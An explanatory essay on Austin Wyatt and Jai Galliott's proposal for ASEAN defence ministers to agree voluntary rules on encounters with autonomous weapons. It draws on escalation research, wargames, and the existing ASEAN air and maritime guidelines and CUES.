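# Austin Wyatt and Jai Galliott's proposal for Southeast Asian rules on encounters with autonomous weapons

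## The authors, the weapons and the institutions involved

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. In 2021 Austin Wyatt and Jai Galliott, two researchers then working in Canberra, proposed that neighbouring states agree on how their forces should behave around such weapons before the weapons arrive. Their chapter, *Proposing a Regional Normative Framework*, argues for common procedures and de-escalation channels within a regional security grouping. Its model is a pair of voluntary guidelines, one for encounters between military aircraft and one for encounters at sea, which the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted in 2018 and 2019. Wyatt and Galliott wanted to keep an accident or a misread signal from growing into a larger fight, and they saw little sign that global talks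 on autonomous weapons would produce rules in time.

By a normative framework they meant shared definitions, expectations and procedures that guide what states do without necessarily binding them in law.

### The authors and the history of the idea

According to the Australian Army Research Centre's profile *Austin Wyatt*, Wyatt earned a doctorate in political science at the Australian Catholic University, held research posts there and at the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales, and in 2022 joined RAND Australia, part of the American policy research organisation. His more recent work, which appears in RAND's publication list for Austin Wyatt up to 2026, deals mostly with defence cooperation among the United States and its allies, including on AI. Galliott writes on the ethics of military technology. Around 2021 he directed a research group on values in defence technology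 at the Australian Defence Force Academy and held fellowships at West Point and Oxford, according to the Centre's profile *Jai Galliott*.

The idea goes back to Wyatt and Galliott's article *Closing the capability gap*, published in the journal *Asian Security* online in 2018 and in print in 2020. They argued that Southeast Asian interest in military drones was growing faster than the fractured international effort to regulate them. They thought ASEAN had a chance to control the spread of drones and lead work on a framework suited to the region. They did not ask its members to give up drones, because aerial and naval drones could help them deal with their security problems if rules were in place to reduce tension and mishaps.

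The longest openly available treatment of the proposal is chapter 10 of Wyatt's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion*. Galliott sat on the panel that confirmed Wyatt's candidature and continued to advise him, but the thesis and its arguments are Wyatt's own. The joint version followed as chapter 16 (pages 259 to 272) of *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an Oxford University Press volume that Galliott co-edited. The emphasis shifted from "safer deployment" in Southeast Asia, in the title of the thesis chapter, to "unintentional or escalatory engagements" in the joint title. The joint abstract is addressed to any regional security grouping, with ASEAN's guidelines as the model to copy. Wyatt also turned the thesis into a book, *The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion*, published in November 2021, which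 repeats the regional proposal in its ninth chapter.

In its description of the Oxford volume *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the publisher complains that the public has had "a heavily one-sided view of Killer Robots". Galliott co-wrote two of the four chapters in the book's opening part, "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons". The regional proposal therefore comes from people who expected these weapons to arrive and saw some good in them.

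### Degrees of autonomy

Most of the weapons in this debate are unmanned systems, vehicles with no crew aboard. Either a person or the machine itself may decide to fire, so Wyatt sorted weapons by who or what controls their "critical functions", the steps of selecting, acquiring, tracking and attacking a target. A person performs these steps from a distance when operating a remotely controlled system such as the American MQ-9 Reaper drone. A semi-autonomous system does part of this work itself, within limits that people have set. One of his examples is the MDARS-E, an American robot sentry that patrolled a fenced site alone, warned intruders to turn back and could fire pepper balls at them while it called for human guards.

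A supervised system selects and attacks targets without waiting for a command, but a human supervisor has a short time to stop it. Warships already carry such weapons. A close-in weapon system in automatic mode scans for incoming threats, alerts the supervisor when it detects one, and fires unless the supervisor overrides it. A fully autonomous system has no such supervisor. On full autonomy, Wyatt started from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which describes a weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

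The categories are hard to separate in practice. South Korea's Super Aegis II, a sentry gun for the border with the North, can identify and engage a human target by itself, yet Wyatt also classed it as supervised and noted a dispute over whether such a gun is autonomous or only "highly automated". When he finished the thesis, no state had publicly acknowledged deploying a fully autonomous weapon. He assumed that people would keep supervising weapons on land, where it is hardest for machines to tell soldiers from civilians. He expected systems at sea and in the air, the two settings the ASEAN guidelines cover, to come closer to full autonomy.

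### Why Wyatt expected a fast spread

Wyatt took the idea of a demonstration point from the political scientist Michael Horowitz. It is the moment when a state's use of a new kind of weapon first shows that it works. Other states then have to respond by adopting the weapon, looking for a counter to it, allying against the state that has it, siding with that state, or trying to stay neutral. Wyatt dated the demonstration point for armed drones to late 2001, when the United States first used one for a stand-off strike. He thought the demonstration point for fully autonomous weapons was not imminent, because no machine could yet identify and choose targets safely without supervision.

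Wyatt and Galliott wanted states to settle their procedures before that moment, which may now be close. Joshua Goldfarb, a US Air Force officer who corresponded with Wyatt in March 2025, called the demonstration phase "very near" in a review of Wyatt's book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

The distinctive part of Wyatt's argument is that smaller states could adopt autonomous weapons early. Aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and intercontinental missiles required so much money and specialised knowledge that only great powers could be early adopters, and smaller states had to seek a great power's protection or band together. Autonomous weapons, he argued, depend mainly on machine-learning code, computer processors, data and mass-produced sensors. These are all dual-use, meaning that civilian industry develops and sells them as well. Software that lets a drone search a building for earthquake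 survivors could also let it search for enemy soldiers. A vehicle with no crew can also do without much of the stealth and protection that make manned aircraft so expensive.

His best evidence came from existing drones. By 2018 civilian models, mostly from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, had appeared in the fighting in Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan and eastern Ukraine, and some were more autonomous than the first version of the Reaper. Restrictive American export policy did little to slow the trade. The United States had authorised only two sales of armed drones by the end of 2018, to Britain and Italy, but ten states, including Myanmar, had already acquired armed drones from China by the end of 2017.

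Wyatt qualified the claim himself. He expected costs to be medium to high for the first developers and low for states that follow. Learning systems need large amounts of data for each task; an autonomous torpedo, for instance, would need data on enemy vessels before a war began. Military machines also need protection against electronic warfare that civilian ones lack. In the *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review, Goldfarb raises a stronger objection, that the autonomy may be cheap but the long-range aircraft and ships that would carry it are not. That seems right, and it limits the argument about low barriers mainly to smaller, shorter-range systems. Such systems could still meet a neighbour's patrol in disputed waters, which is the situation that rules on encounters have to address.

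### Indonesia and Singapore

Wyatt tested the argument on two middle powers, as they stood in 2019 and 2020. One was Singapore, which has a small, ageing population and had the most sophisticated arms industry in Southeast Asia. It had bought Heron drones and Israeli-made Protector unmanned patrol boats, and had issued its own Skyblade drones to army units. It had also given a new directorate for operational concepts 1% of the defence budget in its first year. Singapore had not openly sought armed drones, which Wyatt attributed to its long habit of avoiding weapons its neighbours would find aggressive.

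Indonesia began experimenting in 2003 and moved more slowly. The army dominated the high command, personnel costs took up much of the budget, and the locally built Wulung drone, in production from 2013, had limited endurance and payload. The navy did fund "kamikaze" drones for use against illegal fishing boats. Wyatt concluded that Singapore was well placed to quickly follow a first mover on a limited scale, and that Indonesia would depend on foreign purchases, technology transfer or simpler derivatives.

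Nearly all of this was remotely controlled surveillance equipment. It is good evidence that unmanned systems spread quickly to middle powers, but it is still an inference that autonomous weapons will spread the same way. StratNews Global has since reported that Southeast Asian states are building up drone forces at different levels, depending on their resources, and that China has invested in long-endurance drones to keep a near-constant presence around disputed features such as Scarborough Shoal.

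### The talks in Geneva

States discuss these questions globally through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. Talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014 with an informal meeting of experts and later passed to a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Wyatt cites figures from late 2017 showing that 19 states wanted an outright ban on development, while most of the 63 others with a public position wanted to keep talking. States also disagreed about how to define the weapons. In April 2018 China endorsed a ban on use, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could switch off once activated, that killed indiscriminately, and that went on learning beyond human expectations. Wyatt thought it highly unlikely that any state would deploy a weapon it could not switch off. A meeting in 2017 was cancelled, ostensibly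 for lack of funds, and in August 2019 Russia and the United States opposed treaty negotiations. Only three ASEAN members took part in that month's session, and Indonesia and Singapore, which had not joined the convention, participated through the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of states outside the great-power alliances. By 2021, according to *Proposing a Regional Normative Framework*, the talks had "steadily slowed, and occasionally stalled" over five years, while the technology developed faster.

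### ASEAN and its four security forums

ASEAN had ten members when Wyatt and Galliott wrote: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Its founders set it up during the Cold War, in part to keep the great powers from interfering in the region, and its members also guard their independence from one another. Under their working method, called the ASEAN Way, governments consult informally and in private, decide by consensus, and stay out of each other's internal affairs. Critics find this slow and cumbersome, especially on the South China Sea. Wyatt still credited it with real results in joint military exercises, technology sharing and direct contact between defence establishments.

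Wyatt examined each of the four ASEAN-led forums that deal with security as a possible venue for the rules. One is the East Asia Summit, a meeting of national leaders that dates from 2005. Besides the ASEAN members, it includes Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and the participants account for about 55% of the world's population and economic output. ASEAN wanted to draw the major powers into the region's security arrangements and keep some influence with them. Every participant had to sign a treaty that renounces the threat of violence and upholds non-interference.

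The ASEAN Regional Forum is older and larger, with 27 members. It emerged after the Cold War as an inclusive body for discussion, peaceful settlement of disputes and preventive diplomacy, before most observers saw China as a rival to the United States. Its members have used it to work on the illegal trade in small arms and on humanitarian aid.

The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) admits only ASEAN members. Indonesia led the effort to create it and its wider counterpart at a time when Australia and the United States, frustrated with the Regional Forum, were suggesting security groupings of their own. The ADMM holds regular formal meetings between senior military leaders, intelligence services and defence policy specialists to build trust and military cooperation, mainly on non-traditional security problems such as piracy, terrorism and trafficking. The ADMM adopted the air and maritime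 guidelines.

The wider ADMM-Plus adds the defence ministers and armed forces of the eight outside states that attend the East Asia Summit. It does much of its work through expert working groups on maritime security, counterterrorism, military medicine, mine clearance, disaster relief and peacekeeping. One ASEAN member and one outside state co-chair each group, and the participating forces also train together. Wyatt took this list of subjects as a sign that ASEAN governments had deliberately steered the agenda away from traditional security disputes, where the presence of both China and the United States would have made agreement hardest.

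## How autonomous weapons could turn an incident into a conflict

Wyatt's argument for regional rules begins with unintended escalation, an increase in force that neither side planned, caused by an accident, an error or a misreading. In chapter nine of his thesis, he describes three ways autonomous weapons could make such escalation more likely.

Autonomous weapons could make a government more willing to use force, because it has less to fear from its public if it can coerce a neighbour without risking its own soldiers. Wyatt did not believe that a war between machines would be bloodless, but he worried that governments would use the idea to justify fighting without thinking it through.

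Autonomous weapons could also make governments more willing to provoke each other. Unmanned craft are expendable, and a government can more easily deny having sent one, so it may be tempted to fly one over a disputed island to make a political point. Nobody knows how that government would react if a neighbour shot the craft down. Wyatt added that provocations do harm even when they don't lead to fighting, because they increase the tension between the two governments and the pressure at home not to lose face next time.

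The weapon itself may also malfunction, or it may work as designed and fire at something that meets its criteria but that a person would have left alone. Military aircraft often intercept one another for show. Russian jets "buzz" American patrol planes, and in 2019 South Korean fighters fired more than 300 warning shots near a Russian aircraft. A human operator can usually tell that this is a performance. Wyatt doubted that a machine could, and it might open fire before anyone had time to intervene.

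He also worried that two autonomous weapons could meet on patrol in contested territory and fire on each other. The exchange could draw in nearby soldiers and grow into an unintended war between Southeast Asian states.

But Wyatt also described unmanned craft as a less risky way to assert a claim than sending a warship, and one that states could operate more openly because the craft need less secrecy. Whether an unmanned patrol calms or inflames a dispute depends a good deal on how the neighbouring state interprets it.

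### What a neighbour cannot know

A state can count a neighbour's ships and estimate the range of their guns, but it cannot inspect their software. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes autonomous weapons as practically indistinguishable from remotely piloted vehicles, because autonomy is mostly in the software. Wyatt expected governments in this position to guess at each other's abilities and intentions, sometimes wrongly, and to respond by buying more autonomous weapons.

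*Proposing a Regional Normative Framework* lists difficulty of attribution among the dangers of these weapons. Investigators may not know who sent a craft, though wreckage or a radar track can help. They may also not know whether a person ordered the attack or the weapon fired without an order. To settle that, the owner would have to show its records and code to a rival, and the rival would have to believe them. A state would therefore struggle to prove that its weapon had fired by mistake, and one that had ordered an attack could blame the software. Wyatt thought this would make an accidental engagement between ASEAN members hard to defuse, especially if someone had died.

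States also have no shared view of what destroying an unmanned craft means. One government might shoot down a drone as a stern diplomatic message, assuming this is much less serious than sinking a manned vessel, while the drone's owner might treat it as an armed attack. Wyatt compared this with the Cold War, when few states had nuclear weapons, the superpowers kept tight control even of those they stationed with allies, and commanders on each side could learn how the other behaved. He expected many more states to have autonomous weapons, with many more combinations of rivals and few accepted norms to guide them.

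Greater openness might not remove all of this uncertainty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is not yet a method for verifying whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. The paper is mainly concerned with decision-support models. If the same is true of software inside a weapon, even an honest owner could not fully guarantee what the weapon will do.

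### The accidents Wyatt cites

Wyatt's deadliest example of a malfunction, a South African anti-aircraft gun that killed nine soldiers during an exercise in October 2007, has little bearing on autonomy because no computer selected a target. Lekota (2007), the country's defence minister, told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* that the crews had set their guns to manual that day, which meant aiming them at a ground target and clamping the barrels in place. After technicians repaired a stoppage on the gun at the end of the line, it swung to the left and fired a burst into the crews beside it. Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that, three months after the accident, a military inquiry and the police blamed a mechanical failure and ruled out a software fault. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono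 (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the inquiry found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type.

The other main example is much better, because in this one a machine did pick the wrong target, and it fired before its human supervisors stopped it. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired two missiles at a group of allied ships. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses a missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx, a short-range gun set to automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the Missouri, two to three miles away, but injured nobody, according to the encyclopedia entry *USS Jarrett*.

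Navies knew of this danger before 1991. Two missiles struck the frigate USS Stark in 1987. The Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported its captain as saying afterward that the crew normally kept the ship's Phalanx on manual, because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Keeping a person in control therefore makes a ship more vulnerable to a real and very fast attack, and a navy that fears such attacks will be inclined to leave the automatic mode on.

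People make the same kind of mistake. In 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at friendly fighter jets over the Red Sea and hit one of them. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a call soon followed on a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Jarrett's error shows how an automatic rule that works against missiles can fail when something unexpected appears, though it alone cannot show that machines misidentify targets more often than crews do. A Phalanx stays on its ship and fires only at short range, while an autonomous weapon on a long patrol would meet many more unfamiliar situations, perhaps with no one friendly on the circuit to call out a mistake.

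### The case that leaders hold back

In *Wars are not accidents* (2024), political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that few wars have begun without leaders' approval and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are highest. American policymakers did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers in January 2024, but no war between the United States and Iran followed. Iran's large missile and drone attack on Israel that April did not lead to full-scale war either. Israel and Iran did go to war in June 2025, but Israel began that war with a planned attack.

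If this is right, people will still decide whether a machine's misfire leads to fighting, and unmanned craft may even make that decision easier. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this idea with 28 participants who had military experience, randomly assigned to seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had thirty minutes to write a response plan after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a manned MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

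All three manned-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were all manned-aircraft teams. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer concluded. The drone teams still did not treat the loss as trivial, and several players feared that doing nothing would invite attacks on manned aircraft.

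A follow-up survey of 158 American military officers had a similar result. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a manned aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

Real incidents fit the pattern of states responding less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In June 2019 Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million, when relations were already very tense, according to The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022). President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with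 a cyberattack. Two other incidents were closer to the situation Wyatt had in mind, and neither led to fighting. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and China returned it within days. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and the drone crashed.

Wyatt conceded that neither the Turkish nor the Iranian case had led to an armed response, but he saw no guarantee that Southeast Asian governments would react as calmly to a shootdown between neighbours such as Singapore and Indonesia. There is some reason for his caution, since in all of these cases a great power lost the drone, and great powers have many more. Lin-Greenberg himself expects states with small fleets to lose patience sooner if attacks continue. His players were also all American, and most real decisions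 would involve civilian leaders, who have voters or rivals to think about.

Lin-Greenberg's results also do not rule out Wyatt's concern about provocation. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an MIT News article on his 2025 book, describes leaders as more willing to use drones in disputes and less likely to retaliate when they lose one. In another wargame, he found that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot drones down. The overall risk depends on the number of incidents and the chance that each one escalates. If drones tripled the number of incidents and halved that chance, the risk of a wider conflict would still rise by half. Nobody has reliable figures for either, so the restraint Lin-Greenberg found does not show whether the spread of drones makes a region safer.

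CNAS accepts that major wars have rarely begun by accident but expects a higher risk between China and the United States. The two countries would probably disagree about whose waters or airspace an incident took place in, they have often left their military hotlines unused, and each may see a large advantage in striking first. The disagreement over territory also applies to Southeast Asian states with claims in the South China Sea. ASEAN members probably have much less incentive to strike first because they lack the missile forces that worry CNAS.

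### When machines make the decisions

Lin-Greenberg's games used unarmed, remotely piloted aircraft, and people made every decision. The closest test of Wyatt's fears about autonomy is a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran at RAND for their 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. As Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), they set the game in a future where China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea sought to counter its power, and every side had autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause conflict to escalate just as fast.

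According to RAND, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, which would be risky in practice if the other side could not tell the setting. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but people were killed in the scenario as the game went on, and Wong recalls that it was "a different game after that." RAND called the study exploratory. A single game shows that such escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is or whether the same players would have avoided it with slower weapons.

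Burgess Laird, who contributed to the report, described three ways this could happen in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A state that fears a sudden attack at machine speed has a reason to strike first. Once fighting starts, it may move too fast for leaders to exchange messages. And if one side slows its operations to signal restraint, a weapon programmed to exploit every opening may treat the pause as a chance to attack. Laird was writing about the United States and Russia, but the third problem could arise between any two navies.

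Other experiments are less alarming or less directly relevant. *Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes randomised crisis games in 2023 that varied how far a rival great power had integrated AI. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy, which is some evidence that uncertainty about a rival's technology does not by itself make leaders reckless. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Models from different companies behaved in systematically different ways, so the course of a crisis could depend on which system a government had chosen. That matters for governments taking advice from AI, but is less relevant to a patrol boat's targeting software, which works on a different problem.

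There is therefore fairly good evidence that governments show restraint when they lose a remotely operated craft with nobody aboard. The same is probably true when an autonomous craft is shot down, since no crew dies then either. It might even be true in Wyatt's scenario of two machines destroying each other, as long as no crewed vessel is nearby and governments have time to decide before other weapons respond. RAND's game is a reason to doubt that they would always have that time.

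Lin-Greenberg's drone teams held back largely because nobody had died, whereas every team that lost a crew chose to strike. His findings suggest that if an autonomous boat fired on a neighbour's patrol vessel and killed sailors, the neighbour would probably retaliate. An explanation that the boat had malfunctioned might still calm the situation, but only if the neighbour believed it quickly.

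## The proposed rules and the ASEAN body that would write them

Governments that have agreed beforehand how to warn, identify and call one another are more likely to resolve an accident before it escalates. Wyatt looked for an ASEAN body that could write such procedures for autonomous weapons and chose the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM), which admits only ASEAN members.

### Why Wyatt chose the ADMM

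Wyatt ranked the East Asia Summit last. The United States, China and Russia all attend it, so he expected the same obstacles to consensus as in Geneva. Five of its participants were already developing increasingly autonomous weapons. The summit also has no way to organize practical cooperation between armed forces. He thought the ASEAN Regional Forum was barely better. It has little permanent structure, and because some of its members are rivals, it has tended to avoid subjects that any of them finds sensitive.

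The ADMM-Plus, with its working groups and joint training, came much closer to what he wanted. He still ranked it below the ADMM because China and the United States could delay or interfere with the drafting. The ADMM brings together the forces that would use autonomous weapons in Southeast Asia and excludes both China and the United States. It had also already agreed on two sets of rules for military encounters. However, its rules would not cover Chinese craft.

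Wyatt wanted a new ADMM expert working group on autonomous and remotely operated weapons. He cited as a precedent the ministers' decision to create a cybersecurity working group, though that group belongs to the ADMM-Plus. A closer precedent is in the maritime guidelines, which call for an ad hoc group of policy and technical officials from ASEAN defence establishments to monitor implementation, while the navy chiefs lead on the technical details.

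Wyatt thought it an advantage that governments would not have to formalise the rules or defend them in public. That suits ASEAN's habit of quiet consultation, but ship crews would still have to learn the rules, and engineers would have to build them into any uncrewed craft.

### What the two guidelines contain

The ministers adopted ASEAN's *Guidelines for Air Military Encounters* in Singapore in October 2018 and its *Guidelines for Maritime Interaction* in Bangkok in July 2019 (ASEAN 2019). Both are voluntary and no longer than seven pages, and the maritime guidelines expressly create no obligation under international law. Wyatt regretted the lack of detail on some points, but he thought that even a similar level of agreement on autonomous weapons would be a significant step forward.

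He approved of the drafters' borrowing from rules that navies and air forces already used. The maritime guidelines take their definitions of warships and sea zones from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. For safe speeds, distances and signals, they refer crews to the international collision regulations and to CUES, the voluntary naval code of 2014. The air guidelines also rely on existing rules, in the international convention on civil aviation. A working group on autonomous weapons could borrow most of its procedures too, but not its central definition, because the Geneva talks had not produced one.

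At sea, a crew that meets a ship or aircraft presenting a challenge should warn it and give it a chance to withdraw. Whoever receives a query or warning should identify themselves and answer promptly, and if the two sides misunderstand each other, they should try harder to communicate. After an "untoward incident", the ships should not escalate the situation further and should concentrate on rescuing people. Neither side may board or salvage the other's ship or aircraft without explicit consent. In emergencies that need a quick political decision, any two ASEAN defence ministers can talk over a confidential hotline.

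Military aircraft should identify themselves to each other, keep a safe distance and avoid reckless manoeuvres. Pilots should generally avoid simulated attacks near other military aircraft and, except in cases of distress, should not fire anything towards them. Aircrew should also refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures". Aircraft from outside ASEAN may also follow these rules, but the maritime guidelines apply only between ASEAN members unless the ministers agree by consensus to extend them.

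Both sets of guidelines apply only on or over the high seas. Wyatt saw this as a concession to governments worried about sovereignty, and admitted that it complicated matters in a region with so many territorial disputes. Under the law-of-the-sea convention, the high seas begin where exclusive economic zones end, which can be 200 nautical miles from the coast. Read literally, the maritime guidelines therefore exclude much of the water that Southeast Asian states dispute, which may be a bigger problem than Wyatt suggested. Navies may well apply them more widely, since ships keep many high-seas freedoms inside those zones.

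### How far they already cover unmanned craft

Both sets of guidelines already cover aerial drones. A footnote to the air guidelines counts unmanned aircraft as "military aircraft", and the maritime guidelines count unmanned aerial vehicles as naval aircraft when armed forces use them in maritime operations.

Unmanned boats are a harder case because the maritime guidelines use the law-of-the-sea definition of a warship. CIMSEC, a publisher on maritime security, quotes that definition as requiring an officer in command and a ship "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". A boat with nobody aboard seems not to meet this definition unless its operators ashore count as a crew. *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, describes the meaning of "manned" in current law as disputed.

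The boat might still qualify as a naval auxiliary, a category that the maritime guidelines take from CUES. Koh (2023) quotes the definition in *Confidence and Security Building Measures in Southeast Asia's Maritime Domain*. It covers any vessel, other than a warship, that a state's armed forces own or exclusively control and use for non-commercial government service, and it does not mention a crew. A working group could settle whether uncrewed boats qualify by adding one sentence.

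Even where the guidelines cover an unmanned craft, much of their wording assumes that a person aboard is making decisions. In the air guidelines, the "aircraft commander" determines whether "his or her aircraft" is under threat, and a "prudent pilot" avoids the dangerous manoeuvres. A remote pilot could do both from the ground. Nobody does either during a fully autonomous flight, so responsibility would have to pass to whoever programmed or launched the aircraft. A captain who has asked an approaching aircraft to turn away may also want to hear from somebody with the authority to turn it, even if software could identify the craft over the radio.

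The rule against boarding and salvage matters more for unmanned craft than for crewed ones. Seizing a drone is tempting because there is no crew to capture, and the wreckage of a lost drone may be the best evidence of what it was doing. Such a rule would discourage acts like China's seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016.

### What Wyatt would add

Wyatt wanted ASEAN members to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons based on which critical functions the machine controls. He also wanted them to share expectations about how states may use unmanned craft and how they should respond to a neighbour's. He argued that the region would benefit significantly even if its members agreed on nothing more.

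Wyatt expected governments to resist anything that seemed to infringe their sovereignty, so he suggested offering them technology in return. Access to technology or exchanges of personnel could attract Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia, which want stronger arms industries. Such exchanges also build trust between armed forces, and officers who have worked with a neighbour's systems are less likely to misjudge them. But Singapore, which has the most to share, would gain the least, a problem Wyatt partly recognised. Sharing would also help the weapons spread, and a government might hesitate to show a neighbour software that it may have to use against that neighbour.

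A more ambitious version would add a regional centre for information and coordination. Wyatt's model was ReCAAP, the Asian agreement on combating piracy and armed robbery against ships, under which governments report incidents to a shared centre in Singapore. A similar centre could keep a list of contacts for unmanned patrols and collect reports of near misses. But neither Indonesia nor Malaysia had joined ReCAAP when Wyatt wrote, and a centre for unmanned craft could also fail to attract them. Without Indonesia, it would lack one of the two states his research focused on.

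Wyatt drafted no clauses and proposed no wording for the shared definition. He did not say what would be an appropriate response to a stray unmanned craft, how a craft with no human supervisor should answer a warning, or what its owner should disclose after an accident. He also did not explain how the rules would work in disputed waters or whether they would bind coastguards. A working group would exist to answer these questions, but they are also the ones governments are most likely to disagree on.

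### A worked example

To show how uncertain reactions to a shootdown are, Wyatt imagined Singapore destroying an Indonesian military drone in unclear circumstances. He gave no further details, so those below are hypothetical.

Suppose an Indonesian drone patrolling the South China Sea turns and flies toward a Singaporean frigate. The frigate's captain cannot tell whether the drone is armed, whether anyone is controlling it, or whether its radio has failed, and shoots it down. Officials in Jakarta know only that Singapore has destroyed one of their aircraft, and some suspect it did so to send a message. The frigate starts collecting the wreckage because its captain wants proof that the drone was dangerous. Indonesia sends a patrol ship to collect the same wreckage, and the two crewed ships confront each other.

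Now suppose both governments follow the existing guidelines. The incident would have to happen well away from their coasts, since the strait between Singapore and Indonesia is too narrow to contain any high seas. The captain warns the drone and gives it time to withdraw. After the shootdown, the frigate leaves the wreckage alone unless Indonesia consents, and the two defence ministers talk on the hotline. This leaves much less reason for a second confrontation between the ships, but the captain still has no good way to deal with a drone that does not answer.

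Rules written for unmanned craft could help with that. Every unmanned craft might have to broadcast a contact for a duty officer who can turn it around, and its owner might have to announce immediately if it loses control. After a shootdown, the owner might also have to hand over the craft's control records from the hour before. These examples are invented, and neither Wyatt nor ASEAN has proposed them. Under such rules, the captain calls the duty officer and learns that Indonesia has lost contact with the drone. The captain may still have to shoot it down, but both governments already know that nobody ordered the approach.

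None of this would help much if Indonesia had sent the drone on purpose and lied about it. The clause on records would also be hard to negotiate, because the records might reveal how the drone finds its targets.

### Whether states follow voluntary rules

The main objection to the proposal is that states will ignore voluntary rules as soon as they become inconvenient. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) provides the longest record for testing this. Naval chiefs agreed to the code in April 2014, four months after a close encounter between the cruiser USS Cowpens and the Chinese navy. A senior Chinese officer stressed that it was only a recommendation, and that China would discuss with other countries where and when to apply it. The Chinese and American navies nevertheless practised it together that December and used it afterwards in the South China Sea. American officers noticed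 that Chinese crews communicated more professionally, and in 2019 the commander of the US Pacific Fleet said 99 percent of its interactions with Chinese forces were safe. Koh, who studies naval affairs in Singapore, judged in 2023 that the code was generally effective between navies.

Most of this evidence is the opinion of serving officers and officials, and nobody can say how many incidents would have happened without the code. There were also lapses. An American and a Chinese destroyer had a dangerous encounter in September 2018, and in early 2020 a Chinese warship pointed a laser at an American patrol aircraft.

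Rules for encounters between aircraft have a worse record. China and the United States agreed on detailed rules in 2015, which Koh considers more elaborate than the ASEAN guidelines, but in May 2016 two Chinese fighters flew within 15 metres of an American reconnaissance plane. Reports of major incidents stopped for a time after late 2018, when the ASEAN ministers adopted their air guidelines, but unsafe intercepts later became more frequent. In December 2022 a Chinese fighter came within about six metres of an American aircraft. ASEAN's example may have contributed to the pause, as Koh suggests, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

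A 2018 letter to the South China Morning Post offered an explanation for such failures, arguing that most encounters between Chinese and American forces are deliberate attempts to test limits and send messages rather than accidents. A code for unplanned encounters is of little use when a pilot has been ordered to fly too close.

CUES also leaves out coastguards and the civilian boats that China uses as a maritime militia. In 2016 Singapore proposed extending the code to coastguards, but little came of it. The gap is serious because incidents involving non-military vessels were almost three times as frequent between 2010 and 2022 as those between military vessels, according to Naval News' *Assessing Military and Non-Military Incidents at Sea in Asia-Pacific*. Fulcrum's *Still Legally Relevant* reported in 2026 that incidents between China and the Philippines had become more numerous and more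 forceful over the past decade. The ADMM's maritime guidelines have the same gap, since ministers planned to consider civilian agencies only after testing the rules within their armed forces. Any rules on unmanned craft would need to address this gap early, because a coastguard can operate a patrol drone as easily as a navy can.

There is less to learn from the ADMM guidelines themselves. Koh credits the air guidelines with keeping encounters between ASEAN air forces safe, but he notes that dangerous encounters were already rare and that members had spent decades settling border disputes and building trust. The guidelines may be more a result of good relations than a cause of them. Southeast Asian navy chiefs approved the maritime guidelines only in May 2023, as Inquirer's *Asean navies OK guidelines for maritime interaction* reported, almost four years after the ministers adopted them.

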